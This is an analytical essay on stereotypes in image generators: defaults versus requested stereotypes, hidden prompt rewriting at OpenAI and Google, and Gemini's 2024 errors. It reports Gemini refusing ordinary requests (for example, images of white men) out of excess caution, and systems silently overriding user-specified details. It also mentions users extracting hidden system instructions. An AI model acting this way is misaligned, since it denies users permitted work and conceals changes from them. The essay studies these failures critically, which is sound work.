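# Requested stereotypes and unprompted default bias in generative AI

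## What a user asks for and what a model fills in

Generative AI models turn a written instruction, called a prompt, into content such as an image or a story. The people in that content are sometimes stereotypes. A user may ask for the stereotype, as when a cartoonist requests a Frenchman with a beret and a string of onions. Or a user may ask only for a doctor, and the model adds a stereotype when it fills in details the prompt left open. Several developers permit many requested stereotypes and try to correct unrequested ones. Some critics would restrict both kinds, and others would leave the unrequested ones alone.

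A stereotype is a widely shared association between a social group and a trait, such as Scots and thrift. Philosophers disagree about whether an association must be false or misleading to count as a stereotype. A definition without that requirement suits generated images better, because a single picture of a thrifty Scot isn't false about anyone. Generating the same picture every time can still mislead people.

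### What a prompt leaves open

A description of any reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to show. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives examples. A monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut it with, and a man counting money in a car needs banknotes from some country and a steering wheel on one side or the other. A writer can mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss a gender, but a photographic image of the boss will nearly always suggest one. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies how image models settle such details, using prompts that deliberately omit attributes such as gender, age, ethnicity, clothing colour, background, viewpoint and time of day. Stories also have gaps, but in different places. A writer can leave out a nurse's height, but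 the nurse will probably need a name or a pronoun eventually.

An *underspecified prompt* leaves an attribute open, and a *default* is what the model produces for that attribute. Both terms apply to one attribute at a time, so "a woman doctor" is underspecified for age but not for gender.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls filling in "attribute hallucination" and distinguishes it from getting a requested detail wrong. The distinction is useful, but the name is misleading because it suggests that filling in is itself a mistake. A photorealistic doctor has to be wearing something, even if the user didn't say what. Hutchinson and colleagues described two ways to handle unspecified details. A system can keep the picture as vague as the text, for example by showing stick figures or people from behind, or it can return varied images that cover the possible readings. They argued that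 in both cases the output has to include whatever the user did specify.

### Five prompts

"A doctor" is the standard underspecified prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which accompanied a new image generator in ChatGPT, uses it as an example in a test for bias. Any recognisable doctor fits the prompt, whether a man of sixty or a young woman in a headscarf, and no single image is biased. *Default bias* is a systematic skew across many outputs, such as men in nearly every picture, judged against a stated baseline like census figures or an equal split. Recent models still show such skews. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven leading image generators on emergency scenes, using prompts that gave no demographic details, and found that men dominated the roles of both the person in crisis and the nearest bystander.

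The prompt "the founding fathers" does not specify a race or century, but anyone who takes it to mean the founders of the United States knows both. This is *implied specification*: context fixes an attribute that the user did not name. A model that follows the prompt should always show white men in eighteenth-century dress. OpenAI expects no demographic variation for prompts of this type, and reported that 97% of its new generator's images had the expected attributes, against 92% for its older model, DALL·E 3. Uniformity that would count as bias for "a doctor" is therefore correct here, and Google's Gemini was wrong to vary such images in early 2024. If the user does state an attribute, OpenAI expects the model to follow it "even if that means being historically inaccurate".

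The prompt "a Black teacher in a classroom" comes from *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google's explanation of that error. The user has stated the teacher's race, so an image of a white teacher fails the request. The user hasn't stated the teacher's gender or age, so the model fills them in with defaults that may be skewed. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. In their tests of eight image models, prompts that named one demographic attribute produced more skew in the remaining ones than prompts that named none. They propose keeping what the user stated and varying the rest.

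A user who asks for "a stereotypical Indian person" is asking for the cliché, so an image of an Indian commuter in jeans would fail the request. OpenAI groups this prompt with requests for the founding fathers, as prompts that should have predictable results, and treats changing the person's race as a failure. That seems right for race but less obviously right for other traits, since there are several stereotypes of Indians, of women as well as men, and the user has not picked one. Showing a stereotype is not default bias here because the user requested it, but showing only men across a hundred images might be.

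The prompt "An Indian person" names a group and asks for no stereotype. In 2023 the news outlet Rest of World ran it 100 times through the image generator Midjourney. According to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Journalists reveal major pitfalls of generative AI's stereotyped defaults*, the result was almost always an old man with a beard. Each image follows the prompt, but the set is badly skewed, since few of India's roughly 1.4 billion people are old men with beards. Longreads' *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes* (2023) reports that "A Mexican person" produced someone in a sombrero or similar hat 99 times in 100. "Indian" can also mean Native American, and the same article reports that at least two of the people in the Indian set appeared to wear Native American feathered headdresses.

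Image generators may rely on costume partly because nationality is hard to see. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two AI judges which of two contrasting attributes an image showed. For scenes about nationality whose prompts didn't specify one, one judge answered "neither" for 86% of the images and the other for 93%. A generator that has to make "Indian" visible in a single image has few cues to use, and the most recognisable ones tend to be stereotyped. That would explain some of the stereotyped clothing, such as sombreros, but not why the Indian person is old.

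### One output and a hundred

If a model draws men and women doctors equally often, half of the users who ask for one image will get a man, and they can't tell this model from one that draws only men. Repeating the prompt can reveal the difference. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 people who looked white, male and young. If the model drew men half the time, a set of 20 images would show only men about once in a million tries. Even if it drew men 80% of the time, the chance would be only about 1%. A hundred images would give the share of men to within roughly ten percentage points, but only for that prompt, which is why audits use long lists of prompts.

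The same logic holds for attributes that nobody finds sensitive, such as the colour of a car. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares slow image generators with the faster models meant to replace them. It defines a default as a distribution over whatever the prompt leaves unspecified. Two models may both draw plausible cars but favour different colours, a difference that shows only across repeated samples. Specifying the colour in the prompt shrank the gap between the models by 74% to 90%.

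Unlike a default, a request can be checked against a single image, without a baseline. Dai and colleagues asked the image model Qwen-Image for "a mover helping with relocation" and got a man. They then asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and still got a man in every image they sampled. The example also shows that a strong default can override an explicit request. In scenes where all three images from an open prompt had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for its opposite. Dai and colleagues had selected scenes for which this model had a stereotyped default, so the figures describe hard cases rather than ordinary use. They still weaken one response to complaints about defaults, that anyone who wants something else can ask for it.

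### Where a default comes from

Much of the default bias in image models comes from captions. These models learn from pictures paired with text, and people who write captions tend to mention what is unexpected. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, traced the effect in Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, and LAION, the public collection of captioned web images it was trained on. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones, so the word "mechanic" with no stated gender goes mostly with pictures of men. For engineers, 25% of the training images showed women, but only 10% did where the caption gave no gender. The model also produced 10% women when the prompt gave no gender. It had mostly reproduced the part of its data that resembled the prompt. Over 62 occupations, the model's apparent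 exaggeration of its training data fell from 12.6 percentage points to 4.4 once the researchers compared its output with training images whose captions resembled the prompts.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, later labelled nearly 200 million depictions of people in one version of that collection. A linear fit to counts of which gender appeared with which words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. That is a large share for a linear fit, but it leaves 30–40% to be explained by other causes.

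After this first training, developers adjust a model with further selected examples in a stage called post-training. In 2025, OpenAI said it planned to use more diverse examples at this stage as a remedy. Later changes can also shift a default unintentionally. Yin and colleagues found that the distribution of colours shifted in all 14 replacements they examined, and that the direction depended on how the developers had made the model faster.

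The prompt often does not reach the generator as the user typed it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a setup in which the language model GPT-4 talks to the user and writes the prompts that DALL·E 3 receives, a practice called *prompt rewriting*. Baum and Villasenor could read the rewritten versions. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion, while "rich people" became a ballroom scene with no mention of diversity. For "a successful person", the rewriter added a tailored suit and an office with a view of the skyline. It did not add gender, race or age in any of the 20 versions, so the young white men must have come from the generator.

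Newer systems blur the line between what a user asks for and what a model fills in, because the image generator now often includes a language model that interprets the prompt under standing instructions the user never sees. Park and colleagues found more demographic skew, measured against an equal split, in models built this way than in older designs. Removing the hidden instructions weakened the association with gender at the stage before image generation. OpenAI has taken this approach further. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that develops a basic prompt into a researched one. This mode can also turn a request that breaks the rules into a permissible image, so rewriting can change the request itself as well as a default.

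Filters are the last stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that checks each request before generation and a second model that checks both the inputs and the finished image, blocking whatever violates policy. Such filters can stop a requested stereotype but cannot correct a skewed default, because they examine one request and one image at a time. An image of a male doctor is not a problem on its own, and the skew is visible only across many images of doctors. OpenAI tested this system on categories such as sexual content, hate and violence, but the card reports no measurements of demographic defaults, which the company had published for its 2025 generator.

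### The same picture under two prompts

Developers treat skewed defaults as a fault mainly because of *representational harm*, the damage that depictions of a group can do to its social standing. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) contrasts this with allocative harm, the loss of resources or opportunities such as a job or a loan. Fairness research long focused on allocative harm because the systems that mattered most were sorting applicants. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) argues that generative models are quickly changing that balance.

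It is not obvious where in the process the harm occurs. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does from the effect this has on people, and reserves the word "harm" for the effect. On that view, a picture is not harmful in itself, and its effect can depend a good deal on the prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues give the clearest example. A portrait of a Black woman is inoffensive, and so is the phrase "an angry person", but a system that returns the portrait for that phrase may reproduce an old stereotype.

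Can a developer permit a stereotype on request and also treat the same image as a fault when nobody asked for it? Suppose a user types "a stereotypical Indian person" and gets an elderly Indian man with a long white beard. The image does what the user asked, and it also has the right race by OpenAI's 2025 test. Now suppose another user types "an Indian person" and gets the identical image, as does nearly everyone else who types it. The model has then failed OpenAI's stated aim of showing "a relevant range of possibilities". A developer who accepts both verdicts has to locate the fault outside the image, perhaps in the pattern across outputs or in who chose the content. But images are shared without their prompts, so someone who later sees this one on a website can't tell whether anybody asked for the stereotype. If the harm lies in what viewers take away from the image, it is hard to see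 why the request should matter to them.

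## How corrections of defaults overrode what users asked for

From 2022, OpenAI, Google and apparently Meta corrected skewed defaults by editing users' prompts, which costs far less than retraining a model. Their methods became more sophisticated, but the edits sometimes changed details that users had specified, and most users did not know that their prompts were being edited.

### DALL·E 2: words on a sign

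On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a new technique for DALL·E 2, the image generator it was then previewing to a limited group. The technique was meant to produce images of people that "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It worked "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI reported that users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but it gave no underlying rates. If the figure is a ratio of two shares, at most about 8% of users said so before the change, so the size of the increase partly reflects how uniform the old images were.

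Two days later, OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list. Its announcement, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), described the technique again, with "CEO" as the example. Neither announcement explained how the technique worked, but users found out by giving DALL·E 2 unfinished sentences. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes a test that the Twitter user Andy Baio posted on the day of the first announcement. When Baio entered only "a sign that spells", DALL·E 2 returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa".

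A prompt ending in "a sign that spells" could reveal words the system had added. If the system adds "black" to the end of "a firefighter", the generator receives a description of a Black firefighter, and the user sees nothing odd. If it adds "black" to "a sign that spells", the generator receives an instruction to write that word on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", and his prompt for a pixel-art stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". These words were unlikely to have appeared by chance, because generated images of that period rarely contained legible words unless the prompt supplied them. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the company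 was adding a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

Zhang's first prompt left the person's race and gender open, so the addition worked as OpenAI intended, apart from the stray lettering. But Baio's prompt mentions no person, so OpenAI's rule should not have applied to it. This suggests that the trigger was looser than OpenAI implied in its announcements.

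Offert and Phan accept that the images became more balanced by gender and race, but they object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". That description is accurate, since the generator's associations stayed as they were and the old defaults would presumably have returned if OpenAI had switched the additions off. This may not be a defect, because someone who wants a varied set of firefighters gets one either way. The secrecy is harder to defend. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the secrecy made it hard for the public to judge how much bias the model had inherited.

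### DALL·E 3: a language model as editor

For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to edit prompts, since it can take the whole prompt into account. In early trials, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions of people whose traits the user had not specified. If a prompt lacks specific descriptors, the system adds some before the generator receives it. OpenAI calls this "grounding".

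In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) published parts of ChatGPT's standing instructions, which users had extracted. OpenAI told ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender "using direct terms", and to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. It also told ChatGPT not to change memes, "unseen people" or the origins of fictional characters. Historical figures were not among these exceptions, although an instruction to keep choices "grounded in reality" could have covered them.

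Another instruction made historical figures harder to get right. To avoid depicting real people, ChatGPT had to replace names with generic descriptions that revealed only gender and physique, and to change "president" to "politician" and "king" to "public figure". If ChatGPT followed this rule exactly, a prompt naming an eighteenth-century president would lose the details that implied his race, and the diversity instruction would then apply to him. But ChatGPT did not always leave out race. In one of OpenAI's own examples from the early version, Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician".

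OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that automatically rewriting prompts can alter their meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what the user wanted. The company had particular trouble with what it calls "over-grounding". In one example from the card, ChatGPT described tiny potato kings in front of their palace, then placed "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin" and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park also changed the blurred scenery behind him.

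The card also shows why OpenAI wanted each person described separately. One prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist and specified only the guitarist's race. When the prompt called him Asian, the violinist also appeared Asian, but calling him African did not make her appear African.

OpenAI released a version that scored lower than some others it had tested, citing speed and user experience among its reasons. The scores measured whether each set-up modified prompts as OpenAI wished, and they are meaningful only for comparing the set-ups with one another. ChatGPT scored 60.8 without the tuning and 64.0 with it, and OpenAI released the tuned version. Adding another language model to revise the prompt a second time raised the score to as much as 77.1.

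The rewriting also affected developers who used DALL·E 3 through its programming interface. One of them discovered it by accident and started a forum thread, titled *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, asking OpenAI to document it publicly. When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2024, the rewriter missed many of the cases it was meant for. The phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger the word "diverse", which fits an instruction in Willison's extract to use the word only for groups of more than three. But the same extract required a descent and gender for every person, and the rewritten versions of "a successful person" contained neither. OpenAI may have changed the instructions by then, or GPT-4 may have ignored them. The effect was weak even when the rewriter added "diverse", with slightly fewer than half of the 20 images of "a group of rich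 people" showing some variety of skin tone.

### Gemini: a range of people where none belonged

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. On 20 February, an X user posted its results for the prompt "generate an image of a 1943 German soldier". AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024) describes the troops as coming from diverse ethnic backgrounds. Other users soon posted more examples, including a female pope and a Black pope. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows that Gemini varied the king's ethnicity even when a prompt asked for "a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king".

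Images that drew particular attention showed a Black woman as a US founding father and Black and Asian people as German soldiers. AP could not verify which prompts had produced them, according to its article *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. This matters because a Black founding father is an error only if the user did not ask for one. But Google never disputed the examples, and its explanation fits them.

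By 22 February Elon Musk and others were accusing Google of bias against white people, and the company stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Raghavan published Google's explanation the next day. He attributed the unwanted diversity to tuning that was meant to make Gemini show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the refusals were a separate failure, because Gemini had become more cautious than Google intended and was treating harmless prompts as sensitive.

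Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of. Ars Technica thought that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" into prompts before passing them to Imagen 2, Google's image generator. The main evidence was a post by a user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe its own instructions. That evidence is weak on its own, but a reporter's test supports the same explanation. For *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024), a Tom's Guide reporter requested people from medieval England through ImageFX, another Google tool that used Imagen 2, and the pictures were historically plausible. One informal trial isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Imagen 2 would have produced historically plausible pictures for Gemini if Gemini had passed the prompt on unchanged.

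Users also complained about images that contained no historical error. The news site Quartz reports that a former Google employee posted Gemini's images for "an Australian woman" and "a German woman", and complained that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get the chatbot to show white people. The prompts specified a nationality but not a race, so no single image of a German woman of colour is wrong, but a set with hardly any white women is badly skewed. In this case, Google's correction replaced one skewed default with another, without overriding anything the user had specified.

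The refusals look more like a direct denial of what users asked for. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, quotes a user who had tried and failed to get a picture of a Caucasian man. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* relays an observation that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for white men, and attributes this to prompt rewriting. Google's explanation treated the refusals and the unrequested diversity as separate problems, and they need different fixes. Adding diversity to a picture of the founding fathers reflects missing historical knowledge, while refusing to draw a white man means the system interpreted the request correctly but classified it as dangerous. In its own tests on 23 February, AP found that Gemini also declined to make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen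 Square. Google had already switched off images of people by then, which could explain some of those refusals, but in one case the chatbot's stated reason was to avoid trivialising sensitive topics.

Ars Technica had noticed similar insertions in Meta's image generator in December 2023, and Baum and Villasenor mention that Meta, like Google, drew criticism for images of racially diverse founding fathers. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's method "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably had not had the resources to do it in the time available.

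About six months later, in August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that it was bringing back images of people. The early version was for paying subscribers, in English first, and used the newer generator Imagen 3. Google listed technical improvements, better evaluation sets, adversarial testing and "clear product principles". It continued to bar photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Users could ask Gemini to change an image if the first result was not what they wanted. Google had apologised for Gemini's failure to recognise prompts that should not show a range of people, but it did not explain how the new version would recognise them.

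### Measuring the cost in historical accuracy

Screenshots can show that an error happened, but not how often to expect it. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often these errors occur with a benchmark called DoFaiR. Each of its 756 entries names a historical event and a type of participant, and lists which racial groups or genders took part and which was the largest. Of these entries, 600 cover race and 156 cover gender.

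To build the entries, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o for famous events in various periods and cultures, and for three types of participant in each. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about who those participants were, and GPT-4o used the passages to label each entry. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

Wan and colleagues asked an image generator to show the faces of representative participants in an event. They then repeated the request with one of two phrases from earlier research on reducing bias. One specifies people "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other applies "if all individuals can be" a participant of that type regardless of gender or skin colour. The program FairFace found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial groups and two genders. Its labels describe how the generated faces look,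 and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers make mistakes.

Two of the benchmark's four scores matter most here. The accuracy score is the share of possible groups that a picture gets right, by including a group that took part or leaving out one that did not. The divergence score is the number of groups shown minus the number that took part, divided by the number of possible groups, so a positive score means the pictures show too many groups. The results for DALL·E 3 were as follows.

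| Request to DALL·E 3 | Race: accuracy | Race: divergence | Gender: accuracy | Gender: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| "Diverse" phrase | 56.6% | 28.4% | 71.7% | 21.3% |
| Conditional phrase | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| "Diverse" phrase plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 8.5% |
| Conditional phrase plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

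Wan and colleagues sum this up as a 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity and an 11.03% drop in factual accuracy. The first figure is the average of four increases relative to DALL·E 3's divergence without an added phrase, which were 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because DALL·E 3 showed a surplus gender in only about one picture in ten without an added phrase, compared with about four in ten with either phrase. For race, the surplus rose from about 1.3 groups per picture to between 2.0 and 2.2. Averaged over all four comparisons, divergence rose by about 13 percentage points.

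The 11.03% is also a relative change. Wan and colleagues present it as an average, but this seems to be a slip, because the figure matches only one of the four comparisons, the fall in gender accuracy from 78.36% to 69.72% under the conditional phrase. The average of all four is 11.35%, or about eight percentage points, so the difference is small.

A second, more important oddity is that the four gender scores for DALL·E 3 under the "diverse" phrase are identical, to two decimal places, to those for Stable Diffusion, the other generator in the study. That looks like a copying error. Without that row, the average rise in divergence would be 139% instead of 182%, which is still large. Both headline figures describe DALL·E 3 alone. In Stable Diffusion, the phrases lowered accuracy by roughly three to five points for race and by about one point or less for gender.

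The phrases increased the number of racial groups in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases. Diversity rose and accuracy fell in 26.3% of all gender cases. In the remaining cases, the phrase either had no effect on diversity or increased it without making the picture less accurate.

These results probably don't measure how often ordinary users would have seen such errors. Every entry concerns a historical event, where an added request for diversity is most likely to cause errors, and the phrases are blunter than anything in ChatGPT's instructions. The comparison may also understate the effect of correction. Wan and colleagues ran DALL·E 3 through its API at the default settings, so OpenAI's own rewriter had probably edited even the requests without an added phrase, which may have caused some of the surplus in the first row.

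### Adding the missing facts

Wan and colleagues first tried having a language model think step by step before it wrote the instructions for the image. This helped with race but hardly with gender. The model could correctly infer that only men had taken part in an event, but still plan to include women because of the diversity instruction in the prompt.

Their own method, fact-augmented intervention, gathers facts about the participants' race and gender before generating an image. In one version, a language model supplies the facts itself. In the other, the system searches Wikipedia and a language model extracts the relevant facts from the results. The system then adds the facts to the prompt as instructions, alongside the request for diversity, and sends the prompt to DALL·E 3. Stable Diffusion could not handle prompts that long.

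The Wikipedia version worked better for race. Wan and colleagues report that it improved accuracy about which racial groups took part by more than 22% and accuracy about the largest group by more than 10%. These gains are again relative to the scores with the diversity phrases alone, and amount to about 12 and 7 percentage points. With the retrieved facts, DALL·E 3 was about four points more accurate on race than it had been with no diversity phrase, and roughly as accurate on gender. If OpenAI's rewriter was adding diversity to the plain requests, that could explain part of the gain for race, because the rewriter would be less likely to add a race to a prompt that already states one.

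There are two reasons to discount these gains somewhat. The Wikipedia version builds its searches in the same way as the program that labelled the benchmark and draws on the same encyclopedia, which may inflate its score. Wan and colleagues also say that their method preserves diversity, but a benchmark of historical events can't show whether it would still vary the people in a picture of "a doctor". A system that stopped diversifying would do well on DoFaiR too. The results do show that DALL·E 3 could produce a historically accurate group when the prompt spelled out who belonged in it.

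### One rule for every prompt

OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2 applied when a prompt specified no race or gender. Both "a firefighter" and "the founding fathers" meet that condition. A rule that checks for missing words can't distinguish an attribute that is open from one that context has fixed, and making it stricter or looser doesn't help. The conditional phrase in DoFaiR was meant to put this distinction into the prompt, but DALL·E 3 was no more accurate with it than with the plain request for diversity. The system has to apply information about who the founding fathers were before it adds anything.

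Correction rules often change attributes that the user stated, even though they should be able to detect those words in the prompt. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators for both too little and too much diversity. Most models still showed limited diversity, while many of the methods for increasing it changed demographic attributes that the prompt had specified. The same product can therefore produce uniform pictures for open prompts and unwanted variety for specific ones.

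### Edits that users cannot see

Rewriting a prompt is a smaller problem when the user can read the new version. In ChatGPT, Willison found DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts by clicking on the images. Anyone who did the same and saw "a diverse group" could ask for something else. DALL·E 2's users couldn't see how their prompts had been changed, and most later systems hide the changes too. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They write that users of commercial systems typically can't see the rewriting or switch it off.

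Hidden edits to prompts make it hard to correct a picture by rephrasing the request. Morris quotes a user who asked Gemini for more historically accurate founding fathers and got less accurate ones. The technology site The Decoder describes an experiment with some evidence that rewriting prompts hinders users more generally. Researchers at Berkeley assigned 1,891 people to different image generators. DALL·E 3 produced better results than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting cut that advantage by nearly 58%. The researchers tested rewriting in general, so the loss can't be attributed to diversity edits.

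Rewriting prompts can also add the stereotypes that developers hoped it would remove. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined DALL·E 3's revisions of prompts about people of various nationalities doing everyday activities. The rewriter had added "diverse" to some prompts, but it had also added "traditional" to 88% of the revised prompts about cooking. Urman and colleagues gave the original and revised prompts to image models that do no rewriting of their own, and concluded from the difference in results that the revision itself was causing cultural stereotyping.

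That comparison requires both versions of the prompt. In February 2024, Gemini's users had only their own prompts, the pictures and a post in which the chatbot supposedly described its instructions.

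## The case for permitting requests and correcting defaults

Google apologised for how Gemini corrected its defaults, but never for wanting to correct them. OpenAI has also kept adjusting defaults while permitting more kinds of requests. Both companies seem to hold that developers should even out skewed defaults and let users generate most of the stereotypes they request. On that view, Gemini's diverse founding fathers were a mistake because users who asked for the founding fathers had already specified whom to depict, and therefore what they looked like.

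A strong version of the argument has five premises:

1. A user who asks for a stereotype has decided that there should be one. A user who leaves an attribute open has decided nothing about it, and the developer's system fills it in.
2. A default reaches everyone who leaves the attribute open, and few of them chose it. A requested stereotype goes first to the person who asked.
3. Someone who requests a stereotype knows that it is one. A skewed default looks like an ordinary picture of how things are.
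4. People who name a stereotype usually want it, and people who type "a doctor" usually have no stereotype in mind. Granting requests and correcting defaults therefore serve the same aim, which is to give users what they meant.
5. Refusing a request has costs for the user, and sometimes for the group that the developer hoped to protect.

If these hold, developers should correct skewed defaults and grant requests for stereotypes, except where a request would do serious harm.

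### Who decided that there should be a stereotype

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tend to stop tracing a harm backwards once they reach somebody's free and deliberate act. If a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs someone with it, the stabbing is the buyer's doing, even though it depended on the sale. Requesting a stereotype is also a deliberate act. But a user who types "a doctor" and gets a man did not choose the doctor's gender, so there is no deliberate act by the user between the developer and the skewed default.

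The developer may not have chosen its model's skewed defaults, which come largely from the habits of people who wrote captions long before anyone built the product. The developer is still responsible because it knows about the skew and can change it. OpenAI has adjusted its demographic defaults since 2022, so leaving one alone is now a decision. The argument is weaker for a small group that publishes a model without the means to test it thoroughly, though releasing a widely used tool unchecked can be negligent.

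Critics can object that the developer also built the system that grants the request. A user who types "a stereotypical Indian person" asks for a stereotype but doesn't describe it. The model adds the old man and his long white beard from the same learned associations that skew its default. It also draws the stereotype itself, whereas the shopkeeper doesn't help with the stabbing. The model is more like a commercial illustrator, who can't disown a drawing just because a client paid for it.

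This objection refutes the claim that the user alone is responsible, but not the claim that users are more responsible for stereotypes they request than for ones they don't. An illustrator who draws an ugly caricature on commission shares responsibility with the client. If the client asked only for a man at a market and the illustrator drew the same caricature, the illustrator alone is responsible.

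Anthropic has adopted a comparative rule of this sort in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes the model's intended character and conduct. The company wants Claude to hold its uninstructed behavior to a higher standard than its instructed behavior. It gives the example of a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments, which is worse when done unprompted than on the client's orders, though both may be wrong. The rule is about harm in general, but a developer who applied it to stereotypes would be stricter about defaults than about requests.

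OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows a model to translate, summarise or tidy up text that a user has pasted in, even where the model may not write such text from scratch (OpenAI, October 2025 version). The model must keep to the user's material and add nothing objectionable of its own. OpenAI's stated reason is that the user already has the content, so transforming it adds little risk. But the rule also fits the idea that authorship comes in degrees. A user who describes a caricature feature by feature has authored more of it than a user who asks for "a stereotypical Indian person" and lets the model pick the features. If the model then adds squalor as well as a beard, the developer can't say that the user asked for it.

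### One default and many users

Suppose a million people ask an image generator for a doctor, and it draws men 90% of the time. That is 400,000 more men than an equal split would produce. Requests could match this only if 400,000 people asked for a male doctor because they wanted the cliché. These figures are hypothetical, but for ordinary occupations, defaults probably do produce far more stereotyped images than requests do, since someone illustrating a leaflet about flu jabs has no reason to ask for a stereotype. Nationalities may be different, because a fashion for joke pictures of national clichés could produce a great many requests in a week.

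Users can always ask an image generator for a female doctor, but people tend to accept defaults. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 82% chose to be donors when they had to opt out, compared with 42% when they had to opt in, although switching took almost no effort in either case. Someone using an image generator is in a worse position to switch, because nothing on the screen shows that the doctor's gender was a choice.

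A developer can find fault with a pattern across outputs even when each output is acceptable on its own, and OpenAI already judges some text this way. In one Model Spec example, two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and the model gives Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5. Either score might be defensible, and the violation appears only when someone compares them. OpenAI places this fairness rule among those that no user can override. The rule as written is about helping people make decisions, which a picture of a doctor doesn't do, so it doesn't settle what an image model should draw.

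Scale also matters for requests, because a developer can't consider each one individually. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the response that would be best for the whole group. The people who ask for "a stereotypical Scot" presumably include cartoonists, teachers preparing a lesson on prejudice, many Scots and some people who dislike Scots, so granting the request is a policy towards all of them. But everyone the model gives the picture to has asked for the stereotype, unlike people who receive a skewed default.

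OpenAI uses the same reasoning against refusals. It doesn't want its models to avoid a subject if doing so in every conversation could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". A cartoonist who won't draw a Frenchman with onions has little effect on jokes about the French, because there are other cartoonists. But when a company with hundreds of millions of users refuses, it imposes its taste on a large part of the public.

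A developer that chooses a mix of doctors for all those users also exercises influence on a large scale, but it can't avoid setting a default, whereas it can avoid refusing a request. A generator has to draw some doctor, so the developer will have a default whether or not it has thought about one.

### Recognising a stereotype

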